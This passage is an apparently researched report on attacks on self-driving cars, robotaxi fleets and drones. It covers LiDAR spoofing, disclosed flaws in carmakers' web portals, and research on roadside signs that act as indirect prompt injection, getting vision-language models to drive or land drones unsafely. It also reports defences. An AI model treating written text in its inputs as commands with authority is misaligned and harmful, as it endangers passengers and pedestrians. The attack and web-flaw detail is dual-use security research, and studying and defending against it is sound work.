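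*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) starts from the need for tests on real hardware. It cites a finding by Wang and others that an attack can make a detector miss its target more than 70 per cent of the time and still have no effect on a complete driving system.

### The vehicle that nobody has tested

None of these researchers attacked a current robotaxi with its full set of sensors. Wang and colleagues and Ma and colleagues tested commercial cars with human drivers, in which sign recognition mainly informs the driver. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the brands they tested combined the camera with other sources to recognise signs, and the signs they put up on a car park roof could not have been on any map. A robotaxi's detailed map offers some protection against hidden signs, but false signs could be a harder problem because a sign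 missing from the map may be genuine and new.

Nobody has shown that a LiDAR attack like Sato's would hide a pedestrian from a vehicle that also has cameras and radar. Sato and colleagues argue that sensor fusion is "far from being sufficient as a defense", partly because their attack worked on a complete driving system. But that system relied on LiDAR to detect obstacles, so its crash doesn't show that the attack would defeat sensor fusion. Their point about vehicles with several LiDARs is stronger. Manufacturers avoid pointing two LiDARs at the same area because the units interfere with each other, so an attacker may need to spoof only one of them to hide an object.

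The flood of false pulses also leaves a distinctive scatter of points, which Sato and colleagues think software could easily recognise. The same group's later article, *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), covers detection as well as attack. A robotaxi that recognised the flood could slow down or make a minimal-risk stop, which would protect the pedestrian but still let the attacker halt the car.

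Access is probably the main reason for the gap. Wang and colleagues could borrow or rent their cars, but robotaxi companies do not lend their vehicles to outsiders for attack experiments. Anyone can hail a robotaxi, but attacking one on a public road would endanger other people. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that vehicles such as Waymo's may have countermeasures, and notified companies that use LiDAR before publishing. The companies may have run comparable tests on private tracks, where they could measure an attack's effects at every stage from sensor to brake, but neither study could draw on such results.

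## Experiments with written signs that vehicles read as commands

The sign-recognition systems in the road tests could miss a sign, misread it or report one that was not there. A vehicle that reasons with a vision-language model can also read a sign correctly but mistakenly treat its words as a command.

### How words in a scene become an instruction

An object detector chooses from a fixed list of labels. Whatever a handwritten notice says, the detector can only give it one of those labels or ignore it, so an attacker has to find a pattern that pushes the scores the wrong way. A vision-language model has no such list. One part of it converts the camera image into numbers, and another does the same for the developer's written instructions, known as the prompt. A language model then processes both together:

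answer = language model (encoded image, encoded prompt)

If the model answers "brake" or "turn left", the control software carries out the command. The model receives the words on a placard through the image and the developer's words through the prompt. Both affect its answer, and nothing reliably marks which of them has authority. In this kind of attack, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection, somebody hides an instruction in material that the model should only examine. Chatbots that read web pages have the same weakness.

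Engineers cannot simply train the model to ignore text, because its ability to read is one of the reasons for using it. For example, a slide by Vanhoucke in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* shows a model working out whether a car may park in a certain spot at 4 pm on a Wednesday.

### Signs designed to be obeyed

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested how often a sign could take over such a model's decisions in three tasks. In the first, a drone in an emergency had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. In the second, a research driving system called DriveLM answered questions about six camera views and then chose an action. In the third, a drone had to find a particular police car, and the attacker labelled a different car. The driving images were real street photographs and the drone images came from a simulator. The researchers added the signs digitally.

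Plain signs often failed. When pedestrians were crossing and somebody held up a sign telling the car to go on, DriveLM's output was still to stop. A second plain sign with different wording also failed, but it worked after the researchers changed its colours and kept the same text.

They therefore searched for wording and appearance together. A second language model proposed short phrases and received feedback on which ones had worked. Software then tried combinations of phrase and colour, kept the most successful and sampled more like them. The aim was:

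chosen sign = the sign that produces the attacker's answer in the most training images

A sign chosen in this way does not depend on one exact camera position. In the landing task, signs designed for many images succeeded 71 per cent of the time on new images. Signs designed for a single image succeeded 84 per cent of the time on that image but only 48 per cent on new ones.

Wording mattered more than appearance. In the landing task with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, signs with good wording in plain colours succeeded in 25.5 per cent of trials, and signs with poor wording in optimised colours succeeded in 6.3 per cent. Signs with good wording and optimised colours succeeded in 72.8 per cent. An ordinary adversarial patch, of the kind researchers use against detectors, did badly on the same task, even when designed with full knowledge of a different, open model. It succeeded in 10 per cent of trials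 when it covered 5.5 per cent of the image, and in 40 per cent when it covered almost two-thirds.

The paper's headline success rates are up to 95.5 per cent for aerial tracking, 81.8 per cent for driving and 72.8 per cent for drone landing, but its detailed results give a best figure of 92.5 per cent for tracking. The table below covers tests on images that the researchers had not used to design the signs, and includes a test on a small real vehicle. The "no attack" columns show how often the model gave the attacker's preferred answer without an attack.

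| Task | GPT-4o, no attack | GPT-4o, attack | InternVL2.5, no attack | InternVL2.5, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small vehicle, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL2.5, a smaller model with openly available weights, made many of these mistakes without any sign, so the attack raised its error rate in the driving tests by only about 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues suggest that the signs worked better on GPT-4o because it reads text better. If so, better reading can make a vehicle easier to mislead.

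In the tests with the small vehicle, a second vehicle blocked the way, so the correct answer was to stop. The paper's claim of at least 87 per cent applies only to GPT-4o. The percentages are based on the model's answers to photographs from the vehicle's camera, not on collisions. One of GPT-4o's answers mentioned the obstacle and the risk of hitting it, then gave the sign as the reason for moving forward. A model's explanation does not reliably show how it reached an answer, but this one does show that the sign had not simply hidden the obstacle.

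In a separate simulation, the answers controlled a drone's flight. Without a sign, the drone always landed on a clear roof instead of one covered in debris. With the sign, it landed on the debris in 92 per cent of runs.

### What the attacker has to know

Burbano and colleagues call their attack black-box because the attacker sees only the model's answers, but they assume the attacker can query the same model many times beforehand and knows the vehicle's task and prompt. They argue that prompts often leak or appear in product documents. Such access is plausible for a drone built around a commercial chatbot model, but harder to assume for a robotaxi, whose company trains its own model and does not offer it to the public.

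Attackers may not need to know the prompt. In *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who could only write or project text in the robot's surroundings. They designed the text using a substitute model and tested it in simulated indoor scenes. It misled all six models they tried, with success rates of 75 per cent on Qwen3-VL and 59 per cent on GPT-4o. The robots were household robots, and their software had no independent check on whether a movement was physically safe.

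Text can also disrupt a model without giving it a command. In a 2026 contest on attacking driving models, one team found that meaningless strings of characters worked better than meaningful words, and concluded that its attack worked mainly by visual distraction (*Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge*, 2026). Distraction cannot explain most of the CHAI results, because the choice of words made such a difference there. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes text in a robot's surroundings that makes its model reason for too long, which could leave a vehicle waiting for an answer.

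A written sign, like a sticker, suits an anonymous attacker fairly well. Burbano and colleagues point out that an attacker could show the message on a screen and delete it afterwards. Passers-by can read the sign, but signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked, and few people might understand those in a place where most people speak English. The vehicle's cameras would record the words, which would help an investigator work out what caused the incident but not who was responsible.

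### A genuine road sign and a misleading billboard

Ignoring all text would protect a vehicle from these signs but make it dangerous in other ways. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) give the example of an instruction to turn right, which may direct traffic round a blocked road, belong to a car park unrelated to the journey, or lead the vehicle off a cliff. Because the words are the same in each case, the vehicle has to judge them by their surroundings.

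The researchers edited street photographs to test both errors. An unprotected model that was told to drive ahead turned right instead, following text on a billboard. It also obeyed an instruction to drive forward past a "road closed" sign. These are single examples, and the study's percentages come from image-editing and household tasks. In those tasks, the researchers gave each model a user instruction, added conflicting text to the image, and measured which of the two its plan followed more closely.

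Most of the seven models could read the text, but they often left it out of their plans. GPT-5 followed no misleading text in the image-editing tests, but it also followed only 3.7 per cent of the genuine warnings. These rates are far below those in CHAI, partly because Chang and colleagues first used plain text, and partly because each model also had a user's instruction to follow. When they combined several persuasive tricks in the wording, the average success of misleading text on GPT-4o rose from 7.8 to 28.7 per cent. A robotaxi falls between the two experiments because it has a destination from its passenger but no instruction about whether to wait at the next crossing.

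The proposed defence calls a model three times. The first call only lists any text or symbols in the image. The second compares them with the user's instruction and the safety rules for the setting, and classifies them as helpful or misleading. The third makes the plan, following the text if it is helpful and the user's instruction if it is not. The table gives the results for plain text.

| Model | Released | Misleading text followed, before and after | Genuine warnings followed, before and after |
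|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% → 0% | 3.7% → 97% |
| InternVL3-8B | April 2025 | 3.0% → 2.3% | 5.0% → 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 5.5% → 0.7% | 45.3% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | January 2025 | 1.5% → 0.7% | 2.0% → 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 11.5% → 3.3% | 9.3% → 98% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 8.0% → 0.7% | 65.0% → 99% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | March 2024 | 0% → 0% | 3.0% → 38% |

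Most of the improvement was in following genuine warnings, since few models had followed much misleading text without the defence. The defence also cut the success rate of the more persuasive wording on GPT-4o from 28.7 to 0.7 per cent. A simple filter that removed every embedded instruction blocked all the misleading text, but also all the genuine warnings. In the driving examples, the vehicle with the full defence ignored the billboard and stopped at the closed road. The defence also corrected a drone that a sign had directed to a crowded roof, by comparing the sign's words with the people visible there.

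The defence has two weaknesses that matter for vehicles. Three calls in a row take longer than one, which Chang and colleagues acknowledge is a problem for driving. The more fundamental weakness is that the defence checks whether a sign makes sense, not who put it there. A counterfeit "road closed" sign in a believable place makes sense, and once the second call has classed it as helpful, the third follows it instead of the user. The researchers argue that an attacker has to deceive both the reading step and the judging step, but an attacker using a legible sign wants it to be read correctly, and so has to deceive only the judging step.

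Burbano and colleagues note that authentication would not help either, because a robotaxi has to respond to road workers it has never encountered. A fake road closure would fool many human drivers too. The vehicle would likely stop or take a detour, so the attack would cause a denial of service but probably not a crash.

### Whether newer models resist better

By December 2026, every model in the table was between 16 and 33 months old, so the exact success rates are out of date. The two models in CHAI, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, date from May and December 2024.

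Later work gives little reason to think the weakness has gone. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested misleading text in the view of wearable cameras and found that models with stronger reasoning were not necessarily more resistant. The text was most effective when the model had to make a judgement or tell the wearer what to do, and a model in a vehicle must make similar decisions. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26 per cent on average. Neither result shows how a current model trained for driving would respond to a roadside sign.

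### Which cars and drones use such models

Among driverless cars in service, Waymo's robotaxis are closest to the systems tested in the experiments, but their model has less authority than the one in CHAI. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the model's output as "hints", for instance about a police officer directing traffic by hand after a collision, and says such models are too weak in spatial awareness to drive alone. A diagram by Tsui (2026) in *ML at Waymo* shows that the model's output to the component that produces driving actions includes reasons and pieces of text.

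Waymo's checking layer, which applies physical limits and traffic laws, should reject a path into pedestrians, whatever a sign says. It is less likely to reject a needless detour, which is legal and hits nothing. If written signs affect a Waymo car at all, they are more likely to waste time and block roads than to cause collisions like those in CHAI. Burbano and colleagues used off-the-shelf general-purpose models, while Waymo trains its model on its own driving data and runs a smaller version in the car. Burbano and colleagues expect that training on driving data would not by itself remove the weakness, but they did not test this.

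Some companies give a single model more control. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of networks that turn sensor data directly into steering commands. Whether written language can influence those commands depends on how each company trains its network, and can't be inferred from the term "end-to-end" alone.

Vision-language-action models, which produce driving behaviour as well as text, have their clearest large-scale use in Chinese cars with a human driver. Li Auto's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that mass-produced cars now run its model, which combines perception, prediction and planning for assisted driving. In September, Li Auto began sending a new version to cars belonging to nearly one million users, according to Internet Info Agency's *Li Auto Launches Maha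 VLA 2.0 and OTA 8.6 on September 10* (2026). An earlier Li Auto model interpreted bus lanes and time restrictions, and a rival system from XPENG recognised written road signs, according to KrASIA's *Li Auto advances in self driving tech*. Reading text is therefore useful in these cars, and their models can act on it. A driver who is paying attention can overrule a strange decision.

XPENG (2026) has since removed the step in which its system translated a scene into language before acting. That may remove the most direct way for a written command to influence the car, although any car must still respond to road signs, including false ones. In March, XPENG described the system as supervised, but it had begun testing it in a robotaxi on public roads.

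NVIDIA, which supplies chips and software to carmakers, says developers use its largest driving models, called Alpamayo, to train smaller models that run in the car in their place. Electrek reported that the Mercedes-Benz CLA would be the first production car with NVIDIA's full driving software, again with a supervising driver. A small model might follow written commands as the large one does, or it might lose that tendency along with much of the ability to read. Researchers could find out by testing the small model, but not from results on the large one.

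For drones, the CHAI experiments are further ahead of practice. The landing and tracking systems that Burbano and colleagues cite are research prototypes. *AutoFly* (2026), which presents a drone that navigates with a vision-language-action model, still lists delivery as a future possibility. A delivery drone that follows a planned route and lands at a surveyed site does not need to use a language model to identify a safe roof. That would change if operators let the model decide where to land in emergencies, when the drone has to choose an unfamiliar place quickly. Anyone with access to a roof could then put a sign on it.

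## Disclosed security flaws in connected cars, fleets and drones

An attacker can exploit a flaw in a company's web service from another country, which isn't possible with a misleading sign. Most public evidence about such flaws comes from vulnerability disclosures, in which a researcher finds a flaw, reports it privately, usually gives the company time to fix it, and then publishes an account.

A disclosure can prove that somebody could get into a real product, but not that an attacker did. The number of vehicles at risk is also partly an estimate, because researchers normally send commands only to cars they own or have permission to use, and work out how many others they could have reached from what the system showed them.

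### Carmakers' web services

When an owner unlocks a connected car from a phone, the app sends the request to the carmaker's server. The server checks that the account controls that car and sends the command over the mobile network. The car can verify that the command came from the genuine server, but it cannot detect that the server has wrongly authorised an intruder.

In *Hacking Kia*, Curry describes a flaw that a group of security researchers found in June 2024. Anyone could register as a dealer on Kia's dealer website, then use the account to look up a car's owner and transfer control of the car to someone else. Starting from a licence plate number, the researchers could take over a car in about 30 seconds. On most recent models, they could then locate it, unlock it, start or stop the engine and sound the horn, and the owner received no notification. Curry says the flaw affected nearly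 every Kia made after 2013, but the accompanying list of models shows no usable remote functions on most cars from 2018. The researchers sent Kia four reminders. On 14 August, 64 days after their report, Kia told them it had repaired the flaw.

In November 2024, Curry and another researcher, Shubham Shah, got into a website for Subaru's staff. Curry writes in *Hacking Subaru* that anyone who knew an employee's email address could set a new password for that employee, and that the site enforced its second login check only in the visitor's browser. The site controlled connected Subarus in the United States, Canada and Japan, and held a year of location history for each car, accurate to within 5 metres. The history for Curry's mother's car contained about 1,600 positions. The researchers unlocked a friend's car with her permission. Subaru closed the flaw about 16 hours after they reported it.

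In early 2025, Eaton Zveare found a similar weakness in an unnamed carmaker's portal that more than 1,000 US dealers used. Slashdot's *Security Flaws In Carmaker's Web Portal Let a Hacker Remotely Unlock Cars*, which quotes TechCrunch, reports that an outsider could create a national administrator account. Zveare's conference abstract, in InfoconDB's *Unexpected Connections*, adds that an attacker needed only a person's name to find and start their car. The portal asked for a second proof of identity at login, but administrators could avoid this check by impersonating other users.

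In *Hacking Two Automakers*, Shah and Curry (2026) describe how they got into the login servers of two carmakers, which they agreed not to name. An administration console on the servers still accepted its default password, and the filter meant to block outsiders did not stop them. An intruder could have logged in as any customer on those servers, and could also have diverted the app's notifications away from the owner's phone. Both carmakers repaired the flaw within about two hours. The software supplier's guide had advised removing or protecting the console.

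That July, the same two researchers got into one of the carmakers' Australian systems by a different route. Shah (2026), in *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world*, found administrator credentials in code that a company website sent to every visitor. An attacker could start with a car's number plate and unlock the car. Mascellino (2026), in *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars*, notes that Shah does not say whether the company has fixed the flaw.

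These are ordinary mistakes in web security, and they recur. In *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry*, Curry had already described how a vehicle's identification number was enough to lock, unlock or start cars from Kia, Honda, Infiniti, Nissan and Acura. Kia repaired that flaw, and the researchers later found the new one in a different part of its systems. Staff and dealer websites are especially risky because they give many people access to every customer's information. Curry gives the example of an employee in Texas who can look up a customer in California without raising an alarm, because such searches are part of the job. An intruder using that employee's account would be hard to tell apart from the employee.

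The commands gave an intruder roughly the same control as the owner's app, and none of these apps could steer or brake a moving car. The likely harms were theft, stalking and loss of privacy. A server that sends driving instructions to a robotaxi would be a more serious target.

Two surveys of reported flaws suggest that the risk lies increasingly outside the car. Researchers in Gothenburg examined 413 flaws reported between 2022 and September 2024. *Your car's weakest spot may not be in the car* (University of Gothenburg, 2026) describes a shift from the car's own computers to apps and cloud services, and *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* (McRae, 2026) reports that more than a third of the flaws came from such external systems. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) covers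 a larger collection and places 49.5 per cent of flaws outside the vehicle, including 245 in cloud platforms. Both surveys count only flaws that somebody looked for and reported, and web services are cheaper to examine than cars, so part of the shift may reflect where researchers chose to look.

### A Bluetooth device that the dealer fitted

Flaws took far longer to fix when the weak part was in the car. In *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems*, Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied six add-on systems that let a phone control a car over Bluetooth. Three had critical flaws in how they paired with a phone or checked its identity. Installers wire these systems into the door locks, ignition or immobiliser, so an attacker within Bluetooth range could unlock a car or stop its engine from starting.

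Dealers had fitted one of the devices, KARR, to cars before selling them. Some owners never activated it or knew it was there, but it still listened for connections. UC San Diego's *2 million cars with anti theft systems installed by dealers are at higher risk of theft* (2026) reports at least 2.2 million vulnerable cars, mostly from dealers in Southern California. The researchers reported the flaw in January 2025, and the seller, Acrisure, released an update 18 months later, which each owner had to install. Acrisure considers the real-world risk low, according to Malwarebytes' *Millions of cars could be tracked and unlocked by a hidden security flaw* (2026). Bluetooth's short range partly supports that view, but Yu and colleagues found that public databases of Bluetooth signals could help an attacker locate a particular car.

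| System | Weakness | Vehicles exposed | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kia dealer website, 2024 | Anyone could register as a dealer | Nearly all Kias made after 2013, with fewer functions on older cars | 64 days |
| Subaru staff website, 2024 | Password reset without proof of identity | Connected Subarus in three countries | About 16 hours |
| Two carmakers' login servers, 2026 | Default password | Number not published | About 2 hours |
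| KARR Bluetooth device, 2025 | Faulty pairing or authentication | At least 2.2 million | 18 months, plus installation by each owner |

Central repair was generally quick once the company acted. Kia's 64 days are a reminder that a company can also be slow to act.

### How far to trust "never exploited"

Curry reports that Kia confirmed nobody had used its flaw maliciously, and says the same of Subaru's. The carmaker in Zveare's case found no evidence of earlier use. Mascellino notes that the researchers neither report malicious use of the flaws published in November 2026 nor say whether they checked for it.

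A company can detect an intruder from its records only if the intrusion left a recognisable trace. At Kia, an intruder would have had to change who controlled the car, which would probably have left one. At Subaru, someone who only looked up a car's location through an employee's account might have left only what looked like a normal search. Victims are also least likely to notice and report this kind of silent tracking. Kia's assurance is therefore somewhat easier to believe, though neither company has published how it checked.

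### Drones made by DJI, and an open radio protocol

The Chinese company DJI makes most of the world's consumer drones. In 2023 Schiller and colleagues, at Ruhr University Bochum and the CISPA research centre in Germany, published a study of four popular DJI models. They first examined DroneID, a radio message that DJI drones broadcast so that the authorities can identify them. The message contained the unencrypted positions of the drone and its operator, so anyone nearby with a suitable receiver could find the operator.

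The researchers then sent large numbers of malformed messages to the drones and watched for failures, a technique called fuzzing. They found 16 flaws, which ranged from crashes to the ability to run their own software. An attacker who had first compromised the operator's phone could use it to trigger 14 of them and bring the drone down in flight. On some models, an attacker could also change the serial number to fly under a false identity. DJI repaired the flaws before publication. The researchers did not count the affected drones.

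DJI could repair the firmware, but US remote identification rules now expose operators by requiring most drones to broadcast their own position and that of the control station in a form the public can receive. The Federal Aviation Administration began to enforce these rules fully in March 2024. The broadcasts make anonymous pilots easier to find, but they also help anyone who wants to confront or rob them. Receivers cannot rely on the broadcasts, because a dishonest pilot can switch them off or forge them.

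Many drones that run PX4 exchange commands with the ground through MAVLink, an open standard. Its current version can attach a cryptographic signature to each message, which lets the drone reject commands from strangers, but signing is optional. Without signing, the drone depends on the security of its radio link. If that link is also unsecured, the drone will accept commands from any sender, as the Maroochy sewage pumps did. An operator can remove this weakness by turning signing on and protecting the key.

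### What a robotaxi fleet shares

The disclosed flaws in cars affect vehicles that people own and drive. Robotaxi companies have allowed much less public examination of their control systems, so the risk to them must be inferred from how a fleet operates. Hong (2026) reports in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street* that experts think attackers are more likely to target the systems around a self-driving car than to take over its steering.

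Dispatch software assigns passengers to cars and directs each car to its next destination. An intruder could use it to crowd cars into one street or leave a district without service. The mass-booking prank in San Francisco had a similar effect using ordinary bookings. Dispatch software does not control the brakes, so the main danger is denial of service.

A corrupted map would be harder to notice. If an intruder deleted a stop sign from it, the cameras in every car that downloaded the new version would still normally detect the real sign, so the deletion alone might do little. It could matter a good deal if an attacker also used a patch to hide the sign from the cameras, because the map would no longer provide a backup.

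Software updates give the most control over a car because they can change how it drives. The company digitally signs each update with a secret key, and the car uses a matching public key to check that nobody has altered the file. This check does not help if an intruder steals the secret key or inserts code into the update before the company signs it. Releasing updates gradually limits the damage. If a company with 4,000 cars sends each update to 1 per cent of them first, a fault that appears immediately reaches 40 cars. Malicious code that waits for a set date would get past this precaution.

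Operators have discussed remote assistance with legislators more than any other system, both in written replies to Senator Markey and at a Senate hearing in February 2026. At the hearing, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that some of the company's agents work in the Philippines, and Markey called overseas staff a cybersecurity risk. An agent's location matters less than what a single account can do. Waymo's cars and support system verify each other, but an intruder who had taken over an agent's computer would pass that check.

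An intruder might also overload the agents with requests. If 1,000 cars requested help at once and each request took one minute, the 70 or so agents that Waymo had on duty in February would need about 14 minutes to answer them all.

The replies to Markey describe how the systems should work but do not include results from hostile tests. Companies have good reason to keep those results private, but legislators would need them to judge the claims. Waymo and California's Department of Motor Vehicles did not respond when Hong asked about cybersecurity.

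Accidental failures give a better idea of how many cars an attack could stop. In June 2022 nearly 60 cars belonging to Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, stopped over a period of about 90 minutes after losing contact with a company server. In March 2026 a system failure reportedly stopped at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan, China, some of them in traffic. Nobody has shown that either event was an attack, but an attacker who disabled the same systems could presumably have had the same effect.

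No roadside device could stop as many cars as quickly as a server attack. A device that stopped every passing robotaxi, at ten an hour, would need 400 hours to match a single fault that halts a fleet of 4,000. It would also have to stay in place while the cars' cameras recorded the scene. A server attack is harder to prepare, and a company that separates its systems may confine it to one city. But it can stop many cars from far away, which makes it the more serious threat from a skilled anonymous attacker.

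### AI-assisted intrusion

A web intrusion could still take a lot of work in 2026. In the Australian case, Shah and Curry spent two weeks studying the carmaker's identity system and further days on its filter. AI that can do such work would let more people carry out the same attack. Louay Abdelkader, a manager at the vehicle-software company QNX, told Hong that AI had greatly shortened the time needed to find and exploit flaws.

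Abdelkader's employer sells products for this market, and Hong's article gives no example of an AI-assisted break-in to a vehicle or fleet. The argument is still plausible for web services, where an AI agent can try many requests without going near a car. It applies less to a laser attack, because somebody has to build and aim the equipment. Defenders can use the same tools to search their own websites for default passwords and forgotten credentials, which should help companies that search before attackers do.

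### What UN Regulations 155 and 156 require

The main international rules came from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which also sets vehicle standards for many countries outside Europe. Regulation 155 (R155) covers cybersecurity, and Regulation 156 (R156) covers software updates. Both entered into force in 2021.

R155 has two stages, which *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) summarises. A manufacturer must first show the approval authority that it has a cybersecurity management system, meaning an organised way to identify risks, test its products, supervise suppliers and respond to attacks. The certificate for this system lasts up to three years. The manufacturer then applies for approval of each type of vehicle, with evidence that it assessed the risks to that type and protected against them. The authority checks the documents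 and tests a sample of the protections. After the vehicles go on sale, the manufacturer must monitor them for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year. The regulation's list of threats includes attacks on the servers behind the vehicles, so carmakers are also responsible for securing their web services.

R156 applies the same approach to software updates. The manufacturer must keep a record of the software in each type of vehicle, identify the vehicles each update suits, and assess whether the update changes anything the authority approved. The manufacturer must also protect the update from tampering and inform the user. If an installation fails, the vehicle must return to a working version or a safe state.

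R155 does not prescribe how to assess risk, and most manufacturers follow ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard from 2021. Engineers define the system and list what an attacker could damage. They then describe possible attacks, trace the steps each would take, and rate how serious and how feasible it is. The feasibility rating takes account of time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product and opportunity. One simple way to combine the ratings is:

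risk = 1 + impact × feasibility

Each rating runs from 0 to 2, so the risk runs from 1 to 5. If false advice to a robotaxi could kill somebody, its impact is 2, and with a feasibility of 1 the risk is 3. If a tester then finds that the system accepts a default password, feasibility rises to 2 and the risk to 5. The engineers decide whether to remove the risk, reduce it, share it with another company or accept it, and they repeat the assessment when circumstances change.

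A scale like this works poorly for fleets. A threat to one passenger's life already has the highest impact rating, so a flaw that threatens thousands gets the same rating unless the company also measures how many people are at risk. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* argues for assessing each function separately, with its particular hardware and software versions, because an assessment of the whole vehicle can miss these details.

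### Where the rules bind

The European Union has applied R155 to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Japan and the United Kingdom also use it. China has its own mandatory standards on vehicle cybersecurity and updates, which have applied to new types since January 2026.

The United States does not use this approval system. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA's cybersecurity advice is voluntary. States add some requirements for self-driving cars. California requires a manufacturer to certify that its vehicles can detect and respond to cyberattacks and false commands. According to Hong, the manufacturer must also show that it can monitor and update its fleet safely while following the federal advice. That advice therefore has more force for robotaxis in California than for private cars there.

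Newer rules for automated driving extend the R155 approach to the driving software. In January 2026, UN negotiators agreed a draft global regulation under which authorities would audit a company's safety management, assess its evidence for the vehicle and monitor performance in service. This approach suits software that changes every few weeks better than a single test before sale would.

A vehicle's approval covers what the manufacturer built, so it doesn't cover add-on devices such as KARR. In Europe, many of these devices should come under the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which sets security requirements for connected products but exempts those that vehicle type approval already covers. Since September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and most of its other duties start in December 2027. *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management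 for SDVs* (2026) addresses cases where one component may fall under both the Act and ISO/SAE 21434.

### Whether the rules have worked

R155 has changed what manufacturers sell. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the European Union in 2024 because its older electronics did not meet the regulation and redesigning them was not worthwhile. Removing old designs from sale probably improves security, but such withdrawals are not a measure of how many attacks the rules prevented.

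Approval under R155, which includes an audit of the manufacturer's procedures, has not eliminated basic mistakes. Subaru's staff website gave access to cars in Japan, where the regulation already applied. R155 covers such servers, but Subaru's procedures missed a password-reset flaw that two outsiders found within a day or so. This case alone does not prove that the regulation failed, because the website may have predated the relevant approvals, and there might have been more flaws without the regulation.

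*Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars* (2025) found that a Tesla could connect to a false mobile phone mast and reveal the identity of its subscription, and argues that this raises concerns under R155. *AutoGuardX* (2025) describes an attack through the diagnostic port, the socket that mechanics use, which worked on 11 of 12 vehicles with their factory security. The study's add-on defence stopped the attack on all 12, but this result deserves some caution because the developers tested their own product. A private owner can protect the port by locking the car, but a robotaxi carries strangers unsupervised, so its operator needs to secure the port itself.

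A fair test of R155 would compare similar vehicles sold with and without approval, or compare attacks before and after the rule took effect. Counts of reported flaws cannot replace either comparison, because a rule that makes companies search harder for flaws may raise the count while making cars safer.

### Restrictions on foreign suppliers

A US Commerce Department rule of January 2025 bans communication and automated-driving software with specified links to China or Russia from connected passenger cars, starting with model year 2027. A similar ban on communication hardware starts with model year 2030. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control also may not sell new connected cars in the United States. The concern is that a government could compel a supplier to collect data or disable vehicles through a connection the supplier legitimately controls.

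In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, tested an electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong. It found that Yutong had remote access to the bus for updates and diagnostics, including access to the system that controlled its battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus, but found no sign that it had misused the access. Any company that can update a vehicle remotely has similar power, so the finding does not show whether a supplier is hostile.

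In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made drones and their critical components to a list of equipment that it considers an unacceptable security risk. New models need the commission's approval because they contain radios, so the listing keeps them off the US market. Owners may keep flying the drones they have. In January 2026 the commission exempted some products for the rest of the year, including those that the Defense Department had already cleared.

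It is too early to judge either restriction by its results. The first cars under the software ban reached showrooms only in 2026, and a ban on new drones does not stop people flying existing ones. Neither restriction would have prevented the flaws at the South Korean company Kia or the Japanese company Subaru, and the KARR device came from an American seller. The restrictions address deliberate misuse by a supplier under a foreign government's control, but the disclosed flaws were mistakes that any stranger could have used.

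## Recorded interference with robotaxis in service

Most people who interfere with robotaxis on the street want to stop or damage them, and they use traffic cones, eggs, knives and fire. Nearly all the well-documented cases since 2024 involve Waymo, which has the largest driverless fleet in the United States.

### Cones, covered sensors and a mass booking

In July 2023 activists in San Francisco began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars run by Waymo and Cruise. The cars then stayed still until somebody removed the cones. The group behind the campaign, Safe Street Rebel, posted videos of the method shortly before a state vote on whether both companies could charge for driverless rides at all hours. The group objected that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles and filmed everyone they passed. The cones did no lasting damage, and the state approved the expansion that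 August.

Other people have covered the cars' sensors. *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, describes a San Francisco man who in 2024 tried to cover the sensors of a stopped car with passengers inside, which effectively disabled it. Prosecutors allege that on 4 July 2025 another man dived onto the bonnet of a Waymo in the city's South of Market district and put a cone over its LiDAR. Hoodline (2025) describes that incident as the quiet start of a six-week spree.

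The same month, about 50 people gathered at dusk on a long dead-end street in San Francisco and all ordered a Waymo at once. Hong calls the organiser a "tech prankster". Nobody got in. The cars left after about ten minutes, each customer paid a small no-show fee, and Waymo suspended service within two blocks until morning. The group carried out this denial of service entirely through the ordinary app. Waymo could identify the participants from their accounts and payment details, and the organiser later publicised the prank under his own name. He seems to have expected no serious penalty, and failing to board a taxi you booked is hardly a crime.

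### The Denver eggings

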